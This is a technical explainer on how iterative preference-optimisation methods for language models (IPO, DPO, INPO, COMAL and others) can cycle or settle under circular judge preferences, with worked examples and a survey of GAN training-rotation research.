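Suppose every answer has a score $r_i$ and the judge's preferences are *additive*:

$$P_{ij}=\tfrac12+r_i-r_j.$$

The chance that answer $i$ beats an opponent drawn from $\mu$ is then

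$$p(i\succ\mu)=\tfrac12+r_i-\sum_j\mu_j r_j.$$

The sum is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and the opponents no longer affect the update. The win rates rank the answers in the same order, with the same gaps, whatever the current policy is. Every round therefore pushes the policy in the same direction, so training cannot cycle.

The norm is still not zero. If four answers have scores of 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, the best beats the worst 80% of the time and the norm is 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the fully circular three-style judge. The norm measures the overall strength of the preferences, whether they form a ranking or a circle.

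The fix is to subtract the scores first. Let $\bar r_i$ be answer $i$'s average payoff against all the answers, and replace each entry of the table with

$$\tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}-\bar r_i+\bar r_j.$$

The subtraction turns additive preferences into a table of zeros and leaves rock-paper-scissors unchanged. It can also split measured win rates into a score-like part and a cyclic part. The settling proof still works with $\tilde A$ in place of $A$. Changes in the policy's probabilities sum to zero, and adding a constant to every log-probability has no effect, so the parts of $A$ that the subtraction removes never affect the gap between the two copies. The corrected condition is never stricter than the original, and a judge's strong additive ranking no longer makes it harder to meet.

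Win rates from Bradley-Terry scores are only approximately additive. If three answers have scores of 2, 0 and −2, the first beats the second 88% of the time and the second beats the third 88% of the time. If these win rates were additive, the first would beat the third 126% of the time, but it actually does so 98% of the time. IPO works with win rates, which have a small rotating part here even though the judge has a perfect ranking.

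### Collapse

Collapse is easy to follow with only two answers, because any judge's preferences are then additive. Suppose the judge prefers the first answer 60% of the time, the reference is an even split, and $\beta=5$. Each round multiplies the first answer's log-odds by a fraction $\alpha$ and then adds 0.5.

| $\alpha$ | Final share of the first answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 99.3% |
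| 1 | 100%, in the limit |

At $\alpha=1$ the policy passes 99% after ten rounds and keeps rising. The judge's preference is only mild, but it accumulates without limit because the loop keeps resetting its reference.

Chen and colleagues prove the general version for *strongly transitive* preferences, in which a higher-ranked answer does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. They also require it to do strictly better against at least one. If $\alpha=1$, all the probability goes to the top answer. If $\alpha<1$, every answer keeps some probability, but the top answer's share approaches 100% as $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ grows.

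A more diverse reference policy doesn't help much. In the two-answer example with $\alpha=0.9$, training still ends with a policy that gives the first answer 94% probability, even if the reference gives it only 10%.

Their bound on the top answer's share contains $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$, and they conclude that more on-policy data makes collapse worse. This part of the argument looks weak, because the on-policy share $\lambda$ changes the opponents but not the strength of the $\beta$ term, and it has no effect under additive preferences. In their own simulations of strongly transitive judges, raising $\lambda$ left the final policy slightly *more* diverse.

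Some rankings are transitive but not strongly transitive, and in these an answer's average win rate can be misleading. Suppose answer A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A is the best answer because it beats each of the others more often than not. But against an even mixture of the three, B wins 66% of its comparisons and A wins only 51%, because B almost always beats C.

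With $\alpha=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=5$, and with A, B and C starting at one third each, B climbs to 73% by round 3. By then C has almost vanished, so B has few easy wins left. A starts to gain on B, takes the lead around round 24, and eventually gets nearly all the probability. B's share rises and falls and the lead changes hands, even though the preferences contain no circle. The run is not a cycle, because B's share never recovers.

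### Simulations with human ratings

Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient case, so Chen and colleagues also tried preferences derived from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of answers, they drew one of the five criteria at random and used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in ratings on that criterion into a preference probability.

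Ratings on a single criterion always form a ranking. Cycles can appear when different pairs are compared on different criteria. For example, A may beat B on correctness, B may beat C on coherence, and C may beat A on verbosity. Comparing pairs this way produced 118 matrices with a cycle and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Chen and colleagues left out the remaining 2,455, about a third of the total, which were neither. The example with A, B and C above belongs to this omitted class.

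The count of 118 is less than 2% of the prompts. If coin flips had decided every pair, 62.5% of the matrices would have contained a cycle, so the criteria must mostly agree or tie. The cycles come from drawing criteria at random, which is best read as a rough model of raters who attend to different things in different comparisons. No one in this dataset compared two answers on a randomly chosen criterion, so the 2% doesn't estimate how often human preferences are circular.

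Each simulation started with every answer equally likely and ran for 3,000 rounds. To measure cycling, Chen and colleagues discarded the early rounds and calculated the variance of each answer's probability over the rest. This variance rose with both $\alpha$ and $\beta\lambda$, as the theory predicts, though it differed widely between matrices with the same settings. The variance shows that a policy kept changing, but not whether the policy returned to its earlier positions in the same order or how long each cycle took.

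They also plotted one cyclic matrix in detail. Three of its four answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 73% of the time, and the fourth ties with one of them and loses to the other two. They describe the policy as oscillating without converging at $\alpha=0.45$, $\beta\lambda=8$ and at $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta\lambda=0.4$.

The claim for $\alpha=0.45$ is correct. With those settings the fixed point is unstable, and each cycle near it takes between five and six rounds.

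The claim for $\alpha=0.9$ does not fit the printed matrix. The original settling condition is narrowly unmet, because the norm of the payoff table is 0.538 and the total is $0.9+0.2\times0.538=1.008$, just above 1. Subtracting the scores lowers the norm to 0.464 and the total to 0.993, so the policy must settle from any starting point. Near the fixed point, deviations shrink by about 10% per round, while a full cycle would take around 110 rounds. Any oscillation would therefore shrink to roughly a hundred-thousandth of its original size before completing one cycle, and would barely be visible.

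In another set of simulations, Chen and colleagues added the uncertainty of limited data by replacing each preference probability with an estimate from five simulated comparisons. They kept that estimate for the whole run and repeated the process 50 times. The policy still cycled under strong settings, but the size, timing and period of the swings varied so much between repetitions that averaging the runs partly cancelled them out. A developer who averages several training runs before looking for a cycle could hide it in the same way.

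Small samples can also create circles. If a judge is indifferent among three answers and each pair gets five comparisons, the majorities form a circle one time in four.

The policy in these simulations is a list of four probabilities, not a language model, and each round applies the exact formula. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts. The simulations can't capture this effect.

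### The DPO version

DPO has no simple formula for the next policy, so Chen and colleagues define it indirectly. In each round, DPO gives every answer a score $\theta_i$ such that the win rates predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula match the judge's actual win rates against the current opponents:

$$\sum_j\mu_j\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\sum_j\mu_j\,P_{ij}\quad\text{for every answer } i.$$

The new policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(i)\,e^{\beta\theta_i}$. The judge's preferences enter through the scores, where IPO uses the win rates directly.

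Near an even split, a win rate one percentage point above 50% corresponds to a score of about 0.04, because the Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of one quarter there. DPO therefore reacts four times as strongly as IPO at the same $\beta$. In rock-paper-scissors, equal thirds is unstable when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{16\,a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

A developer who switches from IPO to DPO without changing $\tau$ quadruples the effective step. In the earlier small-step case ($\alpha=1$, $a=0.3$, $\beta\lambda=1$), the swings then grow by 22% per round instead of 1.5%, and a full cycle takes about 10 rounds instead of 37.

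DPO and IPO also differ in which preferences have no rotating part. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's scores are independent of the opponents if and only if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Such a judge gives the same push in every round, so an exact DPO loop cannot cycle. Under IPO, the corresponding preferences are the additive ones. A judge can therefore have a small rotating part under one training rule and none under the other.

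The settling guarantee for DPO is very strict. It requires some off-policy data, and it depends on the probability of the fixed source's least likely answer. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a fixed source that supplies four answers equally often, the guarantee holds only if $\beta\lambda$ is less than $(1-\alpha)/256$. Even with a completely fixed reference, $\tau$ must exceed 128. DPO loops can settle far outside this range, so failing the condition is almost no evidence of whether a particular loop will cycle.

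When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the HelpSteer matrices, cycling again became stronger as $\beta$ and $\lambda$ rose, but $\alpha$ made little difference. The factor of 16 may explain this, because $\alpha^2$ contributes at most 1 to the instability condition and the other term easily exceeds that.

Some DPO runs under strong settings also oscillated for a while with strongly transitive preferences estimated from five comparisons per pair. Chen and colleagues attribute this to DPO's sensitivity to sampling noise.

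## Which training methods would show a cycle, and which would hide it?

If a run doesn't cycle, the judge's preferences may form a ranking, or the training method may have damped the cycling. Liu and colleagues simulated a three-answer game that shows how much whether a run cycles can depend on the method. The judge prefers b to a with probability 0.9, c to b with probability 0.9, and a to c with probability 0.8. The only Nash policy gives a and c a probability of 4/11 each and b the remaining 3/11. Every run started at 20% a, 50% b and 30% c.

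### Five methods under one judge

Iterative IPO circled the Nash policy, as multiplicative weights does. Half of the first answers were b, so c gained first, then a, then b again. At the step size used, $\eta = 0.3$, each cycle takes about 100 rounds in a linear approximation near the Nash policy, and the swings grow by 22% per cycle.

Wu and colleagues' self-play method, SPPO, traced almost the same circle. It differs from iterative IPO only in that it approximates the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The approximation is accurate because a policy always wins exactly half its comparisons with itself. At the start of this run, the logarithm of the constant was off by 0.0004.

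Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave one answer almost all the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round of DPO trains the policy until it almost always gives one answer, and the next round's comparisons then favour the answer that beats it. With exact fitting and the settings they report, one round can't change the policy that much. A preference of 0.9 for c over b corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, so if the policy nearly always answers b, one round multiplies the odds of c against b by only $e^{0.3\times2.2}\approx1.9$.

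The extremes could instead build up over several laps. Near the Nash policy, exact DPO takes about 26 rounds to complete a lap, and its swings more than double with each lap. Sampling could also cause jumps. If a rare answer wins all of its few comparisons, no finite score fits the data, and DPO keeps raising that answer's probability until the optimiser stops.

The other two methods settled, iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) at a policy other than the Nash policy, and Liu and colleagues' own method, COMAL, at the Nash policy itself. Someone who saw only one of these runs would have no reason to suspect that the judge's preferences were circular.

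### How a fixed reference hides the circle

INPO adds a pull toward a fixed reference policy to the IPO update. Its exact update is the last section's loop with only on-policy opponents, a step strength $\beta=\eta$ and a reference refresh $\alpha=1-\eta\tau$. In this section, $\tau$ is the strength of the pull and $\eta$ is the step size. Liu and colleagues used $\tau=0.1$, so each round keeps 97% of the policy's log-probabilities and takes 3% from the reference. Over a lap of 100 rounds, this pull accumulates and leaves only about 6% of the original swing. The log would show a curved path that comes to rest without a second lap.

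The amount of masking depends on how the pull compares with the judge's circular preferences. For small steps, each round turns the policy by an angle of about $\eta\omega$, where $\omega$ measures the strength of the rotation and equals 0.21 in this game. The pull shrinks the swing by a fraction $\eta\tau$. A lap takes $2\pi/(\eta\omega)$ rounds, so the fraction left after one lap is

$$e^{-2\pi\tau/\omega}.$$

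The fraction of the swing that remains after one lap doesn't depend on the step size. It is 5% with $\tau=0.1$ and 74% with $\tau=0.01$. If the judge's circular preferences were half as strong, only about 0.2% would remain at $\tau=0.1$. Regularisation therefore hides weak circular preferences most thoroughly, and most real judges' circular preferences, if they have any, are probably weak.

### How COMAL reaches the Nash policy

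COMAL runs INPO until it has more or less settled, makes the result the new reference, and starts again. If the inner run settles exactly, the new policy $\pi$ and the old reference $\rho$ satisfy

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\rho(y)\,\exp\big(p(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big).$$

This is a proximal update, which measures payoffs at the end of the step. To see why it helps, take logarithms and average them first under a Nash policy $\pi^*$ and then under $\pi$. Subtracting the two results gives

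$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\rho)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)+\frac{p(\pi^*\succ\pi)-\tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, since no policy beats a Nash policy more than half the time. So for any positive $\tau$, every refresh either brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ or leaves it unchanged. The starting distance is finite, so the moves must shrink to zero. Any policy the update leaves unchanged must be a Nash policy, and Liu and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to one.

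COMAL's convergence theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every answer the starting policy can produce. This assumption is hard to defend for language models, although the COMAL paper calls it mild. A language model gives some probability to every string, including gibberish that loses to everything else, and no Nash policy gives such an answer positive probability. COMAL may still converge in these cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

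The inner runs can stop early if their error falls fast enough from one run to the next. The theorem holds if the error of the $t$-th run shrinks like $1/t^4$, which requires the number of inner steps to grow only like $\log t$. The three-answer experiment refreshed the reference 200 times, with 25 inner steps each time. For this setup, the linear approximation predicts a damped oscillation whose amplitude halves with each cycle of about 137 inner steps. With exact inner runs, about 1% of the amplitude would remain after one cycle.

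Refreshing the reference too often brings the cycle back. With these settings and ten or fewer inner steps per refresh, the swings grow. Taking one inner step per refresh is the same as iterative IPO, because the pull toward the reference is zero at the moment of each refresh.

The proof that INPO solves the inner game also requires $\eta\le\tau/(\tau^2+0.5)$, a limit of 0.196 here. The experiment used 0.3 and still settled. One INPO run in the same paper's 42-round language-model experiment used a step size of 500, where the limit would be about 0.0013, so the proof doesn't cover that run.

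### A magnet and a frozen opponent

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, use nearly the same idea. They call the reference policy a magnet because training pulls the policy toward it. With a fixed magnet and a small enough step size, the policy converges to a shifted equilibrium at an exponential rate. Replacing the magnet with each new equilibrium leads to the Nash policy of the original game.

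Their practical algorithm makes a change that matters a great deal for cycling. To save memory, it uses one stored model as both the magnet and the opponent, and replaces it only after a set number of updates. Between replacements the policy trains against a frozen opponent. If that training runs to its end, the result is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\rho(y)\,\exp\big(p(y\succ\rho)/\tau\big).$$

The win rate now compares $y$ with the old policy $\rho$, whereas COMAL's update compares it with the new policy $\pi$. Using the old policy gives the multiplicative-weights update, which spirals outward even if each stage stops early. The convergence theorem applies to an algorithm in which the opponent changes along with the policy, so it doesn't cover the version Wang and colleagues describe for language models, which should cycle under a circular judge. Their language-model runs lasted three or four rounds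 of self-play, too few to show a cycle.

### The stability limit in plain self-play

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies policies defined by parameters, as in a neural network, rather than by a separate probability for each answer. It starts with plain self-play policy gradients and a fixed reference, and shows that this method is the same as online IPO up to scaling and clipping.

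Their convergence proof needs the pull toward the reference to be strong enough:

$$\tau m\ge G^2.$$

Here $G$ limits how much the policy can change when its parameters change, and $m$ measures how reliably a large remaining error produces a large gradient. The difficulty is that the policy is its own opponent, so each update changes the best response to it, and with that the target for the next update. A strong pull keeps that target from moving too fast.

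The paper is inconsistent about whether the limit is real or comes from the method of proof. Its theoretical section leaves the question open and notes that a similar algorithm needs no such condition when it works directly on probabilities. Its experimental section treats the uneven progress of several methods as a demonstration that the condition is necessary. The theoretical section's position is better supported, because a damped oscillation can also make uneven progress while it converges.

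In the three-answer game, the limit falls on the step size. Near equilibrium, INPO settles if

$$\eta<\frac{2\tau}{\tau^2+\omega^2}.$$

Any positive pull $\tau$ is enough to stop the swings if the steps are small enough. At a step size of 0.3, $\tau$ must be above roughly 0.007, and at $\tau = 0.001$, the step size must be below about 0.046. This doesn't settle the question for neural networks, but a developer who sees swings should at least try a smaller learning rate before concluding that the pull is too weak.

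Tiapkin and colleagues' own method, *Nash Prox*, keeps the fixed reference and adds a second anchor, a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights. In one of their experiments, the second anchor's pull is ten times as strong as the fixed reference's. In the idealised version, the second anchor moves only after the policy has nearly settled. They prove that this version converges without the stability condition, up to errors from sampling and the limits of the parameterisation.

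Nash Prox keeps a fixed reference throughout training, so its target is the same shifted equilibrium that INPO reaches. COMAL can reach the original Nash policy because its only anchor moves with the policy.

### Extragradient and optimistic methods

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds a pull toward a fixed reference policy to both steps of the extragradient update. This pull shifts the equilibrium, and with exact win rates the final policy approaches the shifted equilibrium exponentially fast. If the pull is very weak, the final policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the original Nash policy in roughly $1/\varepsilon$ steps.

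When win rates are noisy, the guarantee still allows an error proportional to the noise variance divided by $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$, meaning a weaker pull, reduces bias but allows more random movement around the resting point, which could look like oscillation in a log. The proof also requires a step size below about $1/(2K)$ for $K$ possible answers, which is impractically small for language. Tiapkin and colleagues tested EGPO with a neural network on many game matrices and found that its two steps were not enough to stabilise training.

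The optimistic update needs no reference. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that the update's final policy converges exponentially fast to an exact Nash policy. Like Liu and colleagues, they assume a Nash policy that gives every answer a nonzero probability. The step size must be below 1.25 for a judge whose strongest preference is 0.9.

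The fast convergence begins only after a *burn-in* stage, in which the policy can oscillate. Their bound on the length of this stage grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the Nash policy, so one rare but useful answer could make the bound enormous. Even near equilibrium, the oscillations can shrink slowly. With a step size of 0.3 in Liu and colleagues' game, the swings in an optimistic run are still 82% of their original size after one cycle of 100 rounds. For several cycles, the run would be hard to distinguish from iterative IPO except by its shrinking swings.

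All these guarantees depend on a stable judge. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most proofs assume a fixed, known preference game, while developers must learn the preferences from costly comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lets the preference model change during training and still proves convergence, if the preference model converges quickly enough. But the result covers only the average policy, so individual checkpoints could still cycle.

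### Ratings can remove the circle before training starts

*Direct Nash Optimization* shows how the data pipeline can hide a cycle. In theory, the method is a multiplicative weights algorithm, so only the mixture of the policies from all rounds converges to a Nash policy, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

The practical version uses a language model to rate several of the policy's answers, along with one from a stronger model. It then pairs high-rated answers with low-rated ones and trains on the pairs with DPO. If an answer's rating doesn't depend on which other answers appear beside it, the rating step removes any cycle in the underlying preferences before training begins.

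Rating Liu and colleagues' three answers by their average win rate against an even mixture of all three would give 53% for c, 50% for b and 47% for a. Training on that ranking, with the reference reset every round, would push the policy toward always answering c, even though the judge prefers a to c 80% of the time. The log would show the policy collapsing to c, but not the preference cycle that makes c a poor choice.

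### What does a settled policy mean?

The mixture in the exact Nash policy is part of the solution, because any change in its proportions gives some opponent an advantage. Social choice theorists call such a mixture a *maximal lottery*, a random choice among options, weighted so that no other option beats it on average. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that Nash-based training imitates maximal lotteries when one model learns from a whole population's comparisons.

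The guarantee holds only when the model samples from the mixture, so it disappears if the developer always serves the most likely answer. Here a and c tie for most likely. If the model always gives a, it loses to b 90% of the time, and if it always gives c, it loses to a 80% of the time.

The next table shows how far a fixed reference moves the resting point in the three-answer game.

| Reference (a, b, c) | Pull $\tau$ | Settled policy (a, b, c) | Best opponent's win rate |
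|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 1 | 18%, 47%, 34% | 63% |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 0.1 | 27%, 28%, 45% | 53% |
| Equal thirds | 0.1 | 34%, 28%, 38% | 51% |
| None (Nash policy) | 0 | 36%, 27%, 36% | 50% |

The strong pull in the first row keeps the policy close to where it started, and an opponent that always answers c beats it 63% of the time. The policy has settled, but on a mixture that depends more on the starting model than on the judge.

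A policy can end up mixing several answers because the judge's preferences are circular, because the judge can't tell the answers apart, or because strong regularisation keeps the policy close to its reference even when the judge ranks the answers clearly. Checking whether the mixture depends on the reference doesn't distinguish these cases, because a regularised policy depends on its reference under any judge. Finding out whether the preferences are circular would require the judge to compare the answers in the mixture directly.

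The last table shows the expected trace of each method under a circular judge. The percentages are for Liu and colleagues' game and use their settings where they reported them.

| Method | Trace under a circular judge | What no cycling would show |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO, SPPO | A circle whose swings grow by about 22% per lap | Evidence against a strong circle, if the run is long enough for a lap |
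| Iterative DPO | A faster circle, or jumps between nearly certain answers | The same, after fewer rounds, though a short run can look like a collapse |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization with a frozen opponent | An outward spiral, with one step per replacement of the stored model | Little, unless the run includes many replacements |
| INPO, EGPO, Nash Prox | A curved path or shrinking swings, then rest at a point that depends on the reference | Almost nothing about the judge, unless the pull is very weak |
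| COMAL | Swings that halve each lap, then rest at the Nash policy | Almost nothing once it has settled; early swings are informative |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | A circle that loses about 18% of its swing per lap | Some evidence against a circle early in a long run, little once it has settled |
| Any method trained on fixed ratings | Drift or collapse toward the top-rated answer | Nothing about circles in the preferences behind the ratings |

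## What did the training of generative adversarial networks show about rotation?

Most of the convergence results so far assume a fixed judge. *Generative adversarial networks* (GANs) are designed without that assumption. A GAN consists of a *generator*, which turns random noise into samples such as images, and a *discriminator*, which is trained to distinguish those samples from real data. The generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator corresponds to the policy, and the discriminator to a judge that keeps learning.

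Researchers first looked for rotation in real neural networks by studying GANs, mostly between 2016 and 2020. GAN training often oscillated or failed to converge, and they suspected that the game between the generator and the discriminator caused this. A set of photographs contains no circular preferences, so any rotation had to come from something other than the data.

### Two parameters that chase each other

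Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced GAN training to two numbers, $\theta$ and $\psi$. All the real data sit at zero. The generator always outputs $\theta$, which it should learn to set to zero. The discriminator gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$, with higher scores meaning "more likely to be fake". They call this the *Dirac-GAN*, after the distribution that puts all its probability on one point.

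Suppose $\theta$ starts out positive. The discriminator raises $\psi$ so that positive numbers score higher, and the generator lowers $\theta$ to bring its score down. But $\psi$ is at its largest when $\theta$ reaches zero, so the generator keeps lowering $\theta$ past zero. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and $\theta$ overshoots zero again from the other side.

Near the equilibrium, one simultaneous update with step size $h$ is

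$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-hc\,\psi_t,\qquad \psi_{t+1}=\psi_t+hc\,\theta_t,$$

where $c$ depends on the loss function. It is ½ for the original GAN loss and 1 for a linear loss. In continuous time the eigenvalues are $\pm ci$. They are purely imaginary, which means rotation with no pull inward or outward, and $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant, as for the mass on a spring. With finite steps the multipliers are $1\pm ihc$, so each step increases the distance from equilibrium by a factor of

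$$\sqrt{1+h^2c^2},$$

or $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ when $c=1$. Iterative IPO has multipliers of the same form when the reference follows the policy completely. With the original loss and $h=0.1$, a lap takes about 126 steps and enlarges the swing by 17%.

Developers often update the two networks in turn. In the Dirac-GAN, this stops the outward spiral but not the rotation, as long as the steps are small enough that training doesn't diverge. Giving the discriminator five updates for each generator update doesn't stop the rotation either, and makes it about $\sqrt5$ times faster.

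The remedy that works is a *gradient penalty*, which increases the discriminator's loss as its slope gets steeper. Here the penalty equals $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. The next table shows how the generator's output $\theta$ changes with a linear loss and a step size of 0.5, starting from $\theta=1$, $\psi=0$.

| Step | Simultaneous | Alternating | Simultaneous, penalty $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
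| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 6 | −1.83 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| 9 | −1.40 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Without the penalty, a discriminator that faces a perfect generator has no reason to flatten its slope, so it pushes the generator away again. The penalty supplies the reason. It changes the continuous-time eigenvalues to

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-c^2}.$$

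The real part is now negative, so the swings die away. If the penalty $\gamma$ is at least $2c$, the rotation disappears. Below that level, each simultaneous step multiplies the swing by $\sqrt{1-h\gamma+h^2c^2}$, so the swings shrink only if $\gamma$ exceeds $hc^2$. The penalty acts only on the discriminator, yet the generator settles too. A cycle between a policy and a judge could therefore disappear because of a change to the judge alone.

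The penalty works only if it pulls the discriminator's slope toward zero. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, pulls the slope toward one instead, and Mescheder and colleagues found that training with it does not converge in the Dirac-GAN.

GANs trained on images may fail to converge for the same reason as the two-parameter Dirac-GAN. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training converges near equilibrium if the steps are small enough and the real and generated data are both spread smoothly through the space. The Dirac-GAN breaks that condition because its data occupy a single point. Images probably break it too, since realistic images make up a thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels. Even data that only come close to breaking it can leave the pull toward equilibrium very weak compared with the rotation.

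Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) showed in *The Numerics of GANs* that simultaneous updates converge only if the step size stays below a limit, which is the same as INPO's in the three-answer game. If the rotation is ten times as strong as the pull, the step has to be about a hundred times smaller than it would be without rotation. A run that would converge at a smaller learning rate may therefore circle at an ordinary one.

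### A generator that moves from cluster to cluster

The best-known illustration of rotation is in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016). The real data were points in a plane, in eight tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units, and it and the discriminator took turns updating. The generator put nearly all its samples on one cluster, then moved to another, and never settled, whereas a good generator would have covered all eight.

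According to Metz and colleagues, the movement occurs because the generator gains most by moving its samples to wherever real data are common and generated data are rare. The discriminator then learns to give samples there lower scores, so the generator gains more by moving to another cluster. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, but no cluster beats any other. The eight clusters are equally common in the data, and the scores in each one fall only because the generator has just been there.

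The circular layout of the clusters wasn't the cause either. In another experiment, a recurrent network learning to draw handwritten digits one column at a time produced one kind of digit-like blob after another, although these images have no circular arrangement.

The movement stopped when each generator update took the discriminator's next ten updates into account, a technique called *unrolling*. The generator's samples then spread over all eight clusters. Like the extragradient method, unrolling simulates updates before taking the real step, but it simulates only the opponent's updates.

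Averaging over past discriminators worked less well. Using the last several discriminators together didn't visibly improve stability, and using five from more widely spaced points in training made it worse. An old discriminator is reliable only around the samples it saw in training, so the generator can exploit it elsewhere.

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger ran a similar eight-cluster experiment for 20,000 steps. Under plain simultaneous training, the generator's output jumped between clusters. They measured the eigenvalues near the equilibrium and found most of them very close to the imaginary axis, as theory predicts when the pull toward the equilibrium is weak. Their method, which penalises both networks for large gradients, moved the eigenvalues away from the axis and converged.

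On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the same method made the losses of both networks almost constant, while ordinary alternating training left them fluctuating strongly. Image quality scores improved at about the same rate with both methods, and the steadier method finished only slightly ahead, so strongly fluctuating losses don't necessarily mean that the output is bad. The comparison is imperfect because only the alternating run used batch normalisation.

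### Measuring rotation along a line

Training on eight clusters in a plane is easy to watch, but an image generator has far too many parameters to plot. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) devised a measurement called the *path-angle* to find out whether rotation also occurs in image generators.

The method takes the parameters of both networks at the start of a training run and at a late checkpoint with good results. It draws a straight line from the first set to the second and extends it a little past the second. At many points on the line, it computes the direction in which training would move both networks and records the cosine of the angle between that direction and the line.

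A two-dimensional example shows what to expect. Suppose the line misses the resting point by a small distance $\varepsilon$, and let $s$ be the position along the line, with $s=0$ at the closest approach. If training pulls inward with strength $a$ and rotates with strength $b$, the cosine is

$$\frac{-as+b\varepsilon}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\,\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

With pull alone, the cosine between the direction of training and the line is close to +1 before the resting point and −1 after it, and it changes sign suddenly between them. With rotation alone, training moves at right angles to the line almost everywhere, so the cosine stays near zero. But close to the resting point, the line runs alongside the small circles around it, and the cosine rises to 1 and falls back. Berard and colleagues call this a *bump*. With both pull and rotation, the plot has a bump and a change of sign. In a real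 network the values are much smaller than 1, since one line captures only a little of the motion.

The experiments tested two common GAN losses on three datasets: a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, the MNIST handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Every plot had a bump, which indicates rotation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the plots also changed sign, so training was both rotating and moving inward. One model on the Gaussian mixture showed only the bump, which is close to pure rotation. The eigenvalues had large imaginary parts in all the models, which also indicates rotation.

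This is good evidence that rotation occurs in realistic networks, but not that those networks cycled. The path-angle describes the forces around a checkpoint, not the route the run took. Most of the late checkpoints were stable resting points, so small disturbances there would die away as damped oscillations. The method also needs a late checkpoint near a resting point, and a run that is still cycling widely may never produce one.

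More surprisingly, many of the resting points were not Nash equilibria, even locally, though the generators there still produced good samples. The generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, so it could have improved by moving in certain directions if the discriminator had stayed fixed. But the discriminator would have responded and removed the advantage. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but can stay in the middle if the saddle spins fast enough.

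That finding doesn't carry over directly to a policy trained with a frozen judge, because the win rate is then linear in the policy's probabilities. A policy over a fixed list of answers therefore has no saddle point of this kind where it could settle. When the judge learns too, the policy could settle at a point that looks unstable when tested against a frozen copy of that judge.

### How a penalty shrinks a cycle to a point

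*Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared three update methods on a very simple GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The discriminator had one weight for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, and the generator could only shift a distribution of random noise. From the same starting point and with the same step size, simultaneous updates spiralled outward, alternating updates circled, and extragradient updates settled.

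They then added a penalty on the size of both networks' parameters. As the penalty grew, the outward spiral of simultaneous training turned into a stable loop, called a *limit cycle*, which shrank to a single point at a penalty strength between 0.4 and 0.6. In a version with two parameters, training still diverged or cycled at 0.25 and converged at 0.325, and they calculated a threshold of about 0.269.

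This change is called a *Hopf bifurcation*, and it happens when a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses from growth to decay. In the form that Grimmer and colleagues saw in their GAN, the limit cycle shrinks smoothly, so just below the threshold the swings may be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. In the other form, a run settles only if it starts near the resting point.

Iterative IPO can also have a limit cycle when part of its reference stays fixed, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference removes that cycle too. A developer could therefore test for rotation by repeating a run with increasingly strong penalties and checking whether the swings shrink and vanish. But the test can't identify the source of the rotation, because a penalty damps it whether it comes from two networks training against each other or from circular preferences.

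### A stable GAN in 2025

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* that GANs' reputation for instability left the field with outdated networks and poorly understood tricks. Their model, R3GAN, relies on gradient penalties and a *relativistic* loss, in which the discriminator judges each generated sample against a real one.

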